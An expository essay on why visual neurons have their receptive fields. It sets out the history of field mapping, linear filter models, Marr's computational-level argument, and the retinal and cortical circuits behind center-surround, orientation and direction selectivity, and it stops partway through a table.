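# Why Neurons Have the Receptive Fields They Do: Computational Theory and Mechanistic Description

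## What a receptive field is and how it is measured

A sensory neuron's receptive field is the region and pattern of stimulation that changes the neuron's activity. For a visual neuron, it is a patch of the retina (the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye), or the matching patch of the scene, together with how light in each part of the patch affects the cell. The term also applies to units, the artificial neurons in a computer network. Physiologists have measured the fields of many thousands of cells and found regular shapes. Fields in the retina are round, with a surrounding ring where light has the opposite effect, and fields in the first visual area of the cortex are striped. A mechanistic description explains these shapes by tracing the parts and connections that produce a cell's response, while a computational theory derives the response from the task it serves. The vision scientist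 David Marr argued in 1982 that wiring alone cannot explain why a field has its shape, and the dispute over that claim now extends to the units of trained networks.

### Mapping fields with spots of light

Neurons signal over distance with spikes, brief electrical pulses of uniform size. In the eye, light acts first on photoreceptors. Their signals pass through intermediate cells to the ganglion cells, whose fibers form the optic nerve and carry all the signals the brain receives from the retina. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, counts about 40 types of ganglion cell and defines the goal of a retinal model as predicting their firing from the pattern of light.

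The term "receptive field" is older than recordings from single cells. Pitkow and Meister, in *Neural Computation in Sensory Systems*, trace it to Charles Sherrington, who in 1906 used it for the area of a dog's skin where a touch sets off the scratch reflex. H. Keffer Hartline later applied it to vision. His 1940 paper, *The receptive fields of optic nerve fibers*, defined a fiber's field as the region of the retina that must receive light for the fiber to respond. He opened a frog's eye, split the bundles of nerve fibers until a single active one remained, and moved a spot of light 50 micrometers wide across the retina, marking each place where it produced spikes. The fields were about a millimeter across, far larger than a photoreceptor, so each ganglion cell had to be receiving input from many receptors. Sensitivity was greatest in the middle of the field and fell steadily toward the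 edge.

Hartline had not expected the fibers to respond to light in different ways. In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* (1967), he recalled that some fired for as long as the light shone, while others fired only when it came on and when it went off, or only when it dimmed. Within one frog fiber's field, however, the type of response was nearly always the same wherever the spot of light fell.

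Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, found that ganglion cells in the cat respond differently to light in different parts of their receptive fields. When he placed a spot 0.2 millimeters wide on the middle of one cell's field, the cell fired when the light came on. When he moved the spot half a millimeter away, the cell fired only after the light went off. At a position in between, it fired both times. Most of the cells he studied had this center-surround arrangement, in which the center of the field and the region around it respond to light in opposite ways. An on-center cell is excited by light in the center and inhibited by light in the surround, and an off-center cell has the reverse arrangement. The outlines of these regions were often irregular, with gaps, so the concentric circles in textbook diagrams are an idealization. Because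 the two regions oppose each other, a spot that just fills the center drives the cell harder than a larger one that also covers the surround.

Kuffler also proposed a wider definition of the receptive field. Hartline had counted only places where light made the cell fire, but Kuffler included any place where light excited or inhibited the cell, even if light there could not trigger a spike by itself. Under this definition, a map of the field shows whether light at each place excites or inhibits the cell.

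Most signals from the retina to the cortex pass through the lateral geniculate body, where receptive fields are still round. For *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded 303 cells in the visual cortex and found none with a concentric field. They classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell has side-by-side excitatory and inhibitory regions, separated by straight, parallel boundaries. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions, so lighting the whole field produces almost no response. Hubel and Wiesel could use a map of these regions to predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to a new shape. For many simple cells, the best stationary stimulus was a narrow bar of light covering the central strip, and turning the bar by 5 to 10 degrees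 usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Different cells preferred different orientations.

Hubel and Wiesel's count of 233 simple cells is uncertain. They studied 117 of these cells mainly with moving stimuli, without fully mapping their receptive fields, and acknowledged that some might have turned out to be complex on further study.

Hubel and Wiesel called the remaining 70 cells complex. These cells also responded to bars or edges at one orientation, but maps made with small spots did not predict their behavior. One of them responded to a vertical edge with its bright side on the left anywhere within a 16-degree stretch of the visual field (the full moon covers about half a degree). The mirror-image edge produced the opposite response at every position. Small spots and bars of light had no effect on the cell. Hubel and Wiesel could find no simple arrangement of excitatory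 and inhibitory regions that accounted for such a cell.

### The field as a filter

A map of plus and minus regions can predict a cell's firing quantitatively if each point has a weight, a number for how much light there raises or lowers the firing. In the simplest case, the prediction is the brightness at each point multiplied by its weight, summed over all points. If many cells have the same set of weights, each centered on a different point of the image, together they compute the same sum everywhere. This operation is called convolution, and the set of weights is called a filter. Retinal cells of one type share the same weights only approximately because, as Meister notes, fields in the primate eye change considerably in size between the center of gaze and the periphery.

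A row of six points is enough to show what convolution does. Let their brightness be 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, a dark surface meeting a lighter one, and let the weights be (−1, 2, −1), a crude center-surround field in one dimension. The outputs at the four inner points are:

| Filter centered on | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| second point | −10 + 20 − 10 | 0 |
| third point | −10 + 20 − 20 | −10 |
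| fourth point | −10 + 40 − 20 | +10 |
| fifth point | −20 + 40 − 20 | 0 |

Because the weights add up to zero, the output is zero wherever brightness is uniform, and it would still be zero there if every point were 100 units brighter. The output is nonzero only at the edge, where −10 sits next to +10. Since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, an on-center cell would signal the +10 and an off-center cell the −10.

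Real fields need a smoother description. The usual one for a center-surround field is the difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped curve minus a wider one, which Nelson, in *Visual Responses of Ganglion Cells*, credits to Robert Rodieck in 1965:

W(r) = k_c exp[−(r/r_c)²] − k_s exp[−(r/r_s)²]

Here r is the distance from the middle of the field, and W(r) is the weight at that distance. The center mechanism has peak sensitivity k_c and radius r_c, the distance at which its sensitivity falls to about 37 percent of the peak. The surround has peak sensitivity k_s and a larger radius r_s, defined in the same way. Both mechanisms are most sensitive in the middle of the field, but the center is stronger there because k_c is larger than k_s. Summed over the whole field, the center's weight is πk_c r_c² and the surround's is πk_s r_s², so the response to uniform light is zero when k_c r_c² equals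 k_s r_s².

Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson tested the formula with gratings, which are patterns of light and dark stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark pairs, or cycles, in a given distance, usually one degree of visual angle, so fine stripes have a high frequency. Its contrast is the difference between the highest and lowest luminance divided by their sum. In *The Contrast Sensitivity of Retinal Ganglion Cells of the Cat* (1966), they measured how much contrast a cell needed at each spatial frequency to give the same small response. A cell is more sensitive to a frequency if it needs less contrast. Sensitivity peaked at a middle frequency because very fine stripes average out within the center, while very broad ones cover both the center and the surround, whose effects then largely cancel. For one cat cell that Nelson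 describes, the best frequency was about 0.6 cycles per degree, or one pair of stripes every 350 micrometers on the retina.

The difference of Gaussians fitted all 21 cells that Enroth-Cugell and Robson measured in this way. These were all X-cells, which add up light over their fields approximately linearly. Enroth-Cugell and Robson tested for this by switching on a grating positioned so that half of the field brightened exactly as much as the other half darkened. X-cells did not respond, but Y-cells, the other type, fired both when the grating appeared and when it vanished, which no weighted sum of brightness would predict.

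Any image can also be described as a sum of gratings of different frequencies, orientations and positions. Its power spectrum gives how much of the variation in brightness belongs to each frequency (formally, the squared amplitude of the gratings). Most photographs of natural scenes seem to share a 1/f spectrum (Virgili and Marre, 2025, *Retinal processing of natural scenes*), in which amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency, and power in inverse proportion to its square. Most of the variation therefore lies in broad, gradual changes, and neighboring points tend to have similar brightness. A filter changes this spectrum by passing some frequencies and weakening others.

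For simple cells the standard formula is the Gabor function, a sine wave under a bell-shaped envelope:

G(x, y) = A exp[−x′²/(2σ_x²) − y′²/(2σ_y²)] cos(2πf x′ + φ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The coordinates x and y give the position relative to the middle of the field. The angle θ turns them so that x′ runs across the stripes and y′ along them, which sets the cell's preferred orientation. A is the overall strength, σ_x and σ_y set the extent of the envelope across and along the stripes, and f is the spatial frequency of the stripes. The phase φ slides the stripes under the envelope. At φ = 0 the field has an excitatory strip in the middle with inhibitory flanks. At 90 degrees it has an inhibitory and an excitatory region on either side of a central boundary, like the fields that Hubel and Wiesel found most responsive to edges.

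### Estimating a field from random stimuli

Mapping with spots is slow, and it tests one place at a time. Many laboratories now show the eye a flickering checkerboard in which every square takes a random brightness at every moment, independently of the others. This stimulus is called white noise because it has equal power at all frequencies. The experimenter averages the short stretches of flicker that preceded the cell's spikes. Squares that have no influence on the cell come out medium gray, because they were bright as often as dark. Squares with a positive weight come out brighter than average, and those with a negative weight come out darker. The result, called the spike-triggered average, estimates the receptive field in time as well as space. For a typical ganglion cell, it shows a center and an opposing surround. Each reverses sign further back in time, so the cell responds most to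 change.

The estimated filter is the first half of the linear-nonlinear model. Pitkow and Meister write it as

r = N(S · L)

where S is the list of brightness values at every point over the recent past, L is the list of weights, and S · L is the sum of their products. N is a curve that converts this sum into the firing rate r. It stays near zero until the sum passes a threshold, rises, and levels off at the fastest rate the cell can sustain. The same recording supplies N: one computes S · L for each moment and plots the observed firing rate against it. Filter and curve together then predict the response to any stimulus whatever, which exposes the model to a hard test.

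The model often passes the test with simple artificial stimuli, but changing the stimuli tends to change the filter as well. In 1953, Kuffler found that a cell that fired only at the onset of a 0.2-millimeter spot also fired at its end when he enlarged the spot to 3 millimeters or dimmed the background without changing the spot. Pitkow and Meister show a more drastic change in a locust olfactory neuron, whose response to one odor changes sign when the experimenter varies a second odor at the same time. These changes are partly due to adaptation, the adjustment of a sensory system to the prevailing level and range of stimulation. They also have a geometrical cause, because the model lets the response vary along only one direction in the space of possible stimuli. If the cell's true response surface is curved, the fitted filter is at best a flat approximation, good near the stimuli used to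 fit it and poor elsewhere.

Even in the retina, the model often fails for natural scenes, which are very different from white noise. One cause is that, in Meister's account, a ganglion cell adds up the outputs of many smaller subunits after each has passed through its own threshold. Suppose one subunit receives +5 from a bright patch and its neighbor receives −5 from a dark one. A purely linear cell adds these and gets zero, but a cell whose subunits pass on only positive signals gets 5 and may fire. This is how a Y-cell can respond to a grating that leaves an X-cell silent. Some ganglion cells fire when an object moves differently from its background but not when the whole image moves together, which a single filter with a threshold cannot do. Pitkow and Meister point out that these same cells show an ordinary center-surround field when probed with white noise, and they suspect that such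 measurements reveal little of what retinal circuits accomplish.

Models with several layers of filters and thresholds predict responses to natural movies better. They are also harder to interpret because, as Virgili and Marre warn, many different internal settings can yield the same predictions. The center-surround field is still a sound and repeatable finding for many cells under steady, moderate conditions. A theory that derives the field's shape explains how a cell behaves under those conditions, but may leave much of its other behavior unexplained.

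Kuffler's on-center cells fire when a small spot of light falls on the middle of their receptive field, and they slow or stop firing when light falls on the ring around it. A mechanistic description explains how photoreceptors, the cells between them and the ganglion cell, and the excitatory and inhibitory connections among them produce this response. It does not explain why the cells respond this way, when the retina could have signaled the brightness of each point or subtracted the light in a much wider ring.

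## Marr's argument that wiring cannot say why

David Marr came to this question because he was disappointed with his own theory of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum stores motor skills, and that each of its 15 million Purkinje cells can learn more than 200 patterns of input. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) wrote that the theory might be correct but had not taught him how to program a mechanical arm. He saw the same gap in the physiology of vision. Researchers had found cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but nobody could use the finding to make a computer detect one. He concluded that physiologists describe the behavior of cells without explaining it, because they have not analyzed the problem that behavior solves.

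### The cash register and the three levels

To supply this analysis, Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels at which people can understand a machine that processes information. Marr's illustration was a supermarket cash register. The top level, computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The register adds prices, and it adds instead of multiplying because people's rules for a fair bill match the properties of addition:

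| Rule for a fair bill | Property of the operation |
|---|---|
| Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as the item | Zero has no effect |
| The order of the goods does not change the total | a + b = b + a |
| Paying for the goods in two piles costs the same as paying for them together | (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) |
| Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing | Every number has a negative that cancels it |

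Multiplication breaks the rule about buying nothing, because a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero.

Marr called it a theorem that these conditions define addition, and he counted this uniqueness among the important features of a computational theory. But the algebraic properties in the right-hand column don't define addition on their own. Suppose a register cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root of the result. This operation has all four properties, yet it charges about $4.50 for two items priced at $3 and $4. The everyday rule about two piles does exclude it, since a shopper who paid for the items separately would hand over $7, but that relies on the fact that separate payments add up, which is not part of the algebra.

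The middle level is the choice of a representation and an algorithm. A machine can represent thirty-seven as 37, as XXXVII or, in binary, as 100101, and the representation affects which procedures are easy. The usual way to add Arabic numerals is to start with the last digits and carry. The bottom level is the hardware. An electronic register and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure though they have nothing physical in common, and two engineers once built a tic-tac-toe machine out of wooden Tinkertoys.

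Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so some facts about perception need explaining at one level and some at another. The afterimage of a light bulb is mainly explained by hardware. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions in depth, needs more than a hardware explanation. Some network in the brain must have two stable states, but Marr thought few people would accept an explanation that left out the fact that the drawing fits two solid objects equally well. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), describes four levels instead of three, but in it, too, the problem determines the nature of the computation and the available hardware determines the mechanisms.

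### From feathers to receptive fields

Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers." The structure of a feather and the shape of a wing make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. He granted that the wiring and interactions of ganglion cells and lateral geniculate cells can show how they come to behave as they do. But he wrote that nobody can understand why their receptive fields are round, or why the excitatory and inhibitory regions have their particular shapes, "just by studying their anatomy and physiology."

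According to Marr, a person also needs some mathematics. He mentioned differential operators, which measure how brightness changes from point to point, and band-pass channels, which let through a limited range of spatial frequencies. He also mentioned the uncertainty principle, which limits how narrowly a filter can be confined in both position and frequency at once. His own theory uses this mathematics to explain the ganglion cell as a first step in finding edges.

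The passage is short, and its argument becomes easier to judge in premises:

1. Anatomy and physiology can show how a cell produces its response.
2. They leave open why the cell has this response and not another that the tissue could equally have produced.
3. The task, together with the mathematics of its possible solutions, settles that question.
4. Therefore anatomy and physiology alone cannot explain the shape of the field.

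Premise 2 depends on there being real alternatives. If nerve tissue could produce only one kind of field, a description of the tissue would be enough to explain why neurons have it. This seems unlikely for the retina, whose many types of ganglion cell respond in different ways. But not every mathematically possible filter was necessarily available. Marr noted that hardware favors some solutions over others. A brain has about ten thousand connections per cell, whereas a conventional computer has roughly one per gate, so a computation with many parallel sums suits a brain better than a conventional computer.

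### Three meanings of "why"

The question "Why does the cell have this field?" can be about causes, purpose, or suitability. Marr's example of a jumping spider separates the three. He described its retina as two diagonal strips arranged in a V. If the spider sees a red V on the back of whatever is in front of it, it has found a mate, and otherwise perhaps a meal.

A causal answer describes how the retina develops its V shape and how that shape evolved in the spider's ancestors. An answer about purpose is that the retina helps the spider tell mates from prey. Neither explains why a V is good for that purpose, when a circle or a row of dots might have done as well. A V works because the spider's mates have a red V on their backs. If they lost the mark, the retina would keep its wiring, its history and perhaps even its purpose, but it would no longer suit the task.

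Premise 1 is about the causes at work while the cell responds. Premise 2 is doubtful if it is also about causes, because growth, experience and natural selection produced this wiring rather than another, and biologists study much of that history through anatomy and physiology. Premise 2 is far more plausible as a claim about suitability, because a receptive field's suitability depends partly on things outside the animal. Premise 3 introduces purpose by mentioning a task, then uses mathematics to show which response suits that task.

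The conclusion therefore holds only for a field's suitability. Marr's argument gives no reason to think that the field's shape lacks a complete causal explanation in biological terms. Suitability also cannot cause that shape by itself, because some process such as selection or learning has to connect the cells.

### What belongs to the computational level

Philosophers disagree about how much of this Marr meant to include in his top level. Frances Egan takes its core to be mathematical. In the encyclopedia entry *Vision*, Egan describes the theory of the computation as a precise specification of the function that a mechanism computes, such as adding or averaging. Egan calls explanations of this kind function-theoretic. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) defines them as explanations in which the theorist proposes that a system computes some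 mathematical function and explains how computing it amounts, in the system's normal environment, to exercising a particular ability. Egan's examples include a desert ant that finds its way home by computing the displacement from its current position to the nest, and a network that keeps track of eye movements by integration, or accumulating a quantity over time.

In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Oron Shagrir and William Bechtel accept the mathematical part but think it is only half of what Marr intended, because he always paired what a device computes with why it does so. They present Egan as treating the fact that a visual filter's inputs stand for light as only a "gloss" on the mathematics. They reply that the mathematics explains nothing about seeing until somebody relates it to the world. In their view, a computation is suitable when quantities inside the system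 stand in the same mathematical relation as the things they represent.

The eye-movement network, which Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) also use in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, is a clear case. The network receives signals for the eye's velocity and puts out signals for its position. In the eye, the change in position is the integral of velocity. An eye that turns at 100 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second ends up 5 degrees from where it began. A network that accumulates its velocity signal in the same way will therefore signal the right position. A network that factorized its input, Bechtel and Shagrir's deliberately silly alternative, would send the eye to the wrong place.

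Shagrir and Bechtel also discuss a problem in depth perception that Marr and Poggio worked on. To judge depth, the brain has to match each point in the left eye's image with the point in the right eye's image that comes from the same object. If each eye sees four identical dots, there are 16 possible pairs, of which 4 are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that a dot may have no more than one partner and that the offset between partners must vary smoothly almost everywhere. These rules work because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and because most matter belongs to objects with fairly smooth surfaces.

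Shagrir and Bechtel argue that a system following these rules would not find the right matches in a world of objects covered with spikes. This supports premise 2 better than the example of the feathers does. The same circuit would go from succeeding to failing if only the surfaces around it changed, and no description of the circuit alone can account for that difference.

The two readings are closer than this criticism suggests, because Egan's definition already mentions the normal environment. Egan's encyclopedia entry also explains how facts about the world, such as the rigidity of most objects, make visual problems solvable. The disagreement is mainly over whether such facts are part of the computational theory or separate from it. Premise 3 depends on them either way. Shagrir and Bechtel's reading is also closer to Marr's cash register example, where he described "the other half" of the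 top level as the reason for using addition.

Both readings have to allow for approximation. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Michael Kirchhoff objects that no neuron literally computes the formula in Marr's theory of edge detection, because the formula assumes an infinite, continuous, noise-free image and unlimited precision. He concludes that the mathematics is true of the model and not of the cells, though he allows that it may be approximately true of them. Bechtel and Shagrir claim only an approximate match. That seems enough for an argument about suitability, since a filter can suit a task well without being mathematically perfect.

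A more serious difficulty for premise 3 is finding the right task, since even a flawless derivation of the best solution to the wrong task will not explain the cell. Shagrir and Bechtel fault Marr for approaching this with little empirical study, as if general knowledge of the physical world were enough. They cite work on gannets, seabirds that dive for fish, which showed that the rate at which the image expands specifies the time left before impact, even as the bird accelerates. It took empirical study to establish this. Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, goes further and rejects the task that Marr set for vision as a whole, which was to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene. Edelman argues that even a perfect three-dimensional copy would still need interpreting, and that an animal needs its eyes to give it a grasp of what it can do in its surroundings.

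### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Premise 2 is hard to test on the retina because nobody can look up the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore studied a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, so Jonas and Kording had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) and a simulation of each one. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviors of an animal, and examined the chip with the standard methods of neuroscience while it started each game.

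One method was to disable transistors one at a time, as a researcher might study brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. These are parts of general-purpose circuits, such as those for adding binary numbers, although the usual reasoning would label them, say, the Donkey Kong transistors. In an earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist similarly compares a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the video card is necessary for video.

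In their test closest to mapping a receptive field, Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel sent to the screen. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single smooth peak like those physiologists often find in neurons. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they show as examples has a direct connection with the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.

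Some of the methods did find real structure. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections identified those that hold a digital state and those that control the registers, the chip's small internal stores. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity recovered the clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A test of whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the store for results of arithmetic), but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording judged that these findings fell well short of what engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on the contents of its registers and moves on to the next.

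*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* raises several objections to its own comparison. Brains are analog and massively parallel, a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution does not work like a small team of engineers. The simulated chip also only started its games and never played them. If it had repeated a single arithmetical operation, disabling transistors might have revealed more. The paper replies that the chip should be easier to study in other ways, because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and experimenters can reach every part of it. A comment from Stanford, *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's, so it is unclear what a successful analysis would look like. Marr had recalled a similar doubt about the comparison among neuroscientists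 around 1970. They already knew that recording from single elements of a computer would reveal little, but the brain seemed easier to study this way because they had worked out what some single cells do.

The study is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it may appear. Jonas and Kording asked how the parts of the chip produce its computation. According to premise 1, anatomy and physiology can show this, so the poor results count mainly against particular methods of answering the question. The simulation bears more directly on premise 2. The wiring diagram let them reproduce the state of every transistor, but they still relied on outside knowledge to identify which ones form an adder. They suggest that a researcher with a strong understanding of binary encoding might be able to find such a circuit. That understanding comes from Marr's upper two levels.

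The comparison between a processor and a retina is also limited because a processor runs separate programs. The same transistors run every game, and Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall in a program stored outside the chip, so no method could recover the purpose of either game from the processor's wiring. A ganglion cell loads no such program, so its connections may well reveal more about its use.

### The word "just"

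Physiologists can reply to Marr that Kuffler, Hubel and Wiesel made their discoveries without any computational theory. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that the findings in the cortex came long before Marr's work. Besides mapping receptive fields, experimenters often called simple cells edge detectors, which is a claim about what the cells are for. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, conceded that most physiologists had approached vision with "computational" prejudices about the visual system's goal, and that these had been useful.

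Marr, however, denies only that one can understand receptive fields "just" by studying anatomy and physiology. A physiologist who guesses that a cell detects edges relies on knowing, independently of the recordings, that objects have edges and that an animal benefits from finding them. The history is therefore compatible with Marr's argument, which concerns what anatomical and physiological evidence can establish alone, regardless of who made the discoveries or in what order.

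This defense makes Marr's conclusion more modest, since hardly any physiologist has worked without some idea of what a cell might be for. The remaining dispute is whether an informal idea is enough. Poggio thought it was not, because such ideas were seldom explicit and never rigorous. The case of the edge detector supports him. Marr reports that when researchers tried to program computers to find edges, they discovered that important edges in a scene often leave no detectable change of brightness in the image, while textured surfaces produce many spurious edges. Shimon Ullman, Marr's former student, writes in the foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision* that this work made it clear that simple cells could not be edge detectors by themselves. They could contribute, but reliable detection would take a more elaborate circuit with many cells.

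## What wiring explains: center-surround, orientation and direction selectivity

Marr granted that anatomy and physiology can show how a cell comes to respond as it does. For three well-studied responses, physiologists know enough about the circuits to predict how a drug, an injury or a missing cell type will change them. The center-surround field and the preference for one direction of motion arise in the retina, and the simple cell's preference for one orientation arises in the cortex.

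### The center and its surround

The center of a ganglion cell's receptive field comes from the direct route through the retina, which runs from photoreceptors to bipolar cells to ganglion cells. Light reduces a photoreceptor's signal. Off-bipolar cells follow that signal and respond to darkening, while on-bipolar cells invert it and respond to light. Both kinds excite ganglion cells, so a ganglion cell with input from on-bipolar cells fires when light reaches the photoreceptors that feed those bipolar cells.

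Two other classes of cell carry signals sideways across the retina. Horizontal cells collect input from photoreceptors over a wide area and inhibit photoreceptors in return. When light falls on the ring around the center, the photoreceptors there signal less, which makes the horizontal cells less active. The photoreceptors in the center are then inhibited less and signal more, as they would if the center had gone darker, so an on-center ganglion cell fires less. Amacrine cells, which act one stage later, are excited by bipolar cells and inhibit bipolar cells, ganglion cells and one another.

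It was long unclear how much of the surround horizontal and amacrine cells each supply, because a recording from a ganglion cell shows only the total. Drug experiments gave conflicting results for amacrine cells, and genetic methods disabled horizontal cells so slowly that the rest of the circuit had time to compensate. Manu, McIntosh and colleagues, in *Synchronous inhibitory pathways create both efficiency and diversity in the retina* (2022), avoided both problems in the salamander. They put a fine electrode inside one horizontal or amacrine cell while an array of electrodes recorded the spikes of many ganglion cells. They recorded the cell's voltage during a flickering stimulus, then repeated the same flicker while injecting current timed to amplify or cancel the voltage changes.

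Amplifying an amacrine cell's signal strengthened the surround of nearby ganglion cells, and cancelling it sometimes made the surround almost disappear. The center barely changed in either case. The affected part of the ganglion cells' receptive fields matched the amacrine cell's own receptive field. Horizontal cells had the same kind of effect, with the same timing, but over a larger area. The surround from amacrine cells averaged 332 micrometers across at half its height, and the surround from horizontal cells averaged 740 micrometers.

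Manu and colleagues then modeled each ganglion cell's field as a center plus these two components in varying proportions. The model accounted for 93 percent of the variance in 1,382 measured fields, which is strong evidence that the two components are enough to build the surround. However, the spatial test of horizontal cells used only three horizontal cells, and other amacrine cells may duplicate the contributions measured.

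Some surrounds matched the horizontal component alone and others the amacrine component alone, but the balance between center and surround was nearly constant. Manu and colleagues suggest how the wiring could maintain this balance. An amacrine cell has its own surround, which comes partly from horizontal cells. Because the amacrine cell inhibits the ganglion cell, this surround reaches the ganglion cell with its sign reversed and cancels part of the wide horizontal component. Adding amacrine inhibition would therefore narrow the ganglion cell's surround without strengthening it.

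Horizontal and amacrine cells contribute to the surround in proportions that differ between animals and even between neighboring cells. Horizontal cells appear to dominate the surround in primates, according to *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* (2026). *A presynaptic source drives differing levels of surround suppression in two mouse retinal ganglion cell types* (2024) describes two types of mouse ganglion cell that receive input from the same types of bipolar cell but have surrounds of very different strength. Amacrine cells cause the difference by regulating individual bipolar synapses a few tens of micrometers apart.

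How a horizontal cell inhibits a photoreceptor has been harder to settle. *Versatile functional roles of horizontal cells in the retinal circuit* (2017) lists three proposals: release of the transmitter GABA, a direct electrical effect through channels in the membrane, and a change in acidity. If the first is right, horizontal cells that cannot package GABA for release should lose their influence on photoreceptors. *Targeted Deletion of Vesicular GABA Transporter from Retinal Horizontal Cells Eliminates Feedback Modulation of Photoreceptor Calcium Channels* (2016) reports that the feedback disappeared in mice when the packaging protein was removed from these cells alone.

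### Rows of thalamic cells

Cells in the lateral geniculate body of the thalamus have round receptive fields, yet the simple cells they excite prefer bars at one orientation. Hubel and Wiesel proposed in 1962 that a simple cell receives input from geniculate cells whose field centers lie in a row. Suppose five on-center cells in a vertical row each contribute 2 units of excitation when a bright bar covers their center, and the simple cell fires above 6 units. A vertical bar covers all five centers and supplies 10 units, so the cell fires, whereas a horizontal bar covers only one center and supplies 2 units, which is too little. A parallel row of off-center cells would add a neighboring strip where darkness excites the simple cell.

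The proposal was still controversial more than thirty years later. One difficulty was explaining how cells respond at high contrast. If the bar's contrast rises enough to multiply every input by four, the vertical bar supplies 40 units and the horizontal bar 8, which is now above the threshold, so the cell should respond to every orientation. Sclar and Freeman showed in *Orientation selectivity in the cat's striate cortex is invariant with stimulus contrast* (1982) that real simple cells do not behave like this.

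Inhibition within the cortex could solve the problem. If other cortical cells subtract 2 units at low contrast and 8 at high contrast, regardless of orientation, the horizontal bar leaves zero at both contrasts, while the vertical bar leaves 8 at low contrast and 32 at high contrast. Some theorists went further and argued that the thalamic input was poorly organized for orientation, and that interactions among cortical cells produced most of the tuning.

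Clay Reid and Jose-Manuel Alonso tested the wiring directly in *Specificity of monosynaptic connections from thalamus to visual cortex* (1995). In cats, they recorded simultaneously from pairs of geniculate and simple cells with overlapping fields. If the simple cell's firing shows a sharp peak above chance within a few milliseconds of the geniculate cell's spikes, the geniculate cell probably excites it directly. Hubel and Wiesel's proposal predicts that on-center cells connect to a simple cell where their centers fall on an on-strip of its field, and off-center cells where theirs fall on an off-strip. The connections largely followed this rule.

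That left open whether the thalamic input is tuned enough without help from the cortex. In *Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex* (1996), David Ferster, Sooyoung Chung and Heidi Wheat recorded the voltage inside simple cells while cooling the cortex, which silences most cortical cells but leaves the thalamic fibers able to excite their targets. If the tuning came from other cortical cells, cooling should have flattened it. The responses to gratings became much smaller, but their orientation tuning hardly changed.

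Neither experiment excludes a role for cortical inhibition. Cooling showed that tuned input reaches the cell, but it did not explain why the cell's spikes stay selective at high contrast. One answer that needs no special inhibition comes from *The contribution of noise to contrast invariance of orientation tuning in cat visual cortex* (2000). Anderson, Ferster and colleagues found that random fluctuations in voltage sometimes carry a weak input over the threshold, so at low contrast a cell can still fire for orientations somewhat away from its preferred one. This keeps its tuning from becoming too narrow.

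Lien and Scanziani ran a comparable test in mice (*Tuned thalamic excitation is amplified by visual cortical circuits*, 2013). They silenced the cortex's excitatory cells by using light to activate its inhibitory ones, rather than by cooling. The remaining thalamic input made up about a third of a cell's total excitation and had much the same orientation tuning as the total. Its on- and off-regions overlapped but were offset, and the offset predicted the preferred orientation. This supports the core of Hubel and Wiesel's proposal, that the positions of the thalamic inputs set the preference, although the arrangement is looser than two neat rows. In these cells the surrounding cortex mainly amplifies a preference already present in the thalamic input.

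### Inhibition from one side

Some ganglion cells in the rabbit fire vigorously when an object crosses their receptive field in one direction (the preferred direction) and hardly at all when it moves in the opposite direction (the null direction). Mapping the field with stationary spots does not reveal this selectivity, because the cell responds at most points both when a light comes on and when it goes off. Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The mechanism of directionally selective units in rabbit's retina*, therefore looked for the cause in the order in which points in the field are stimulated.

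They first ruled out simpler explanations. Distortion by the eye's optics could not be responsible, because two cells in the same patch of retina could prefer opposite directions. The response delay also did not change steadily across the field. They then moved an edge behind slits of different widths and found that some cells could tell the two directions apart when the edge was visible over as little as a tenth of a degree, even though their fields were several degrees across. So the mechanism had to be small and repeated many times within each field.

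To find out how it works, Barlow and Levick lit two narrow slits, A and B, first separately and then in quick succession. The order A then B imitated motion in the preferred direction. The table gives the average number of spikes when the slits came on:

| Distance between slits (sixtieths of a degree) | A alone plus B alone | Null order (B, A) | Preferred order (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
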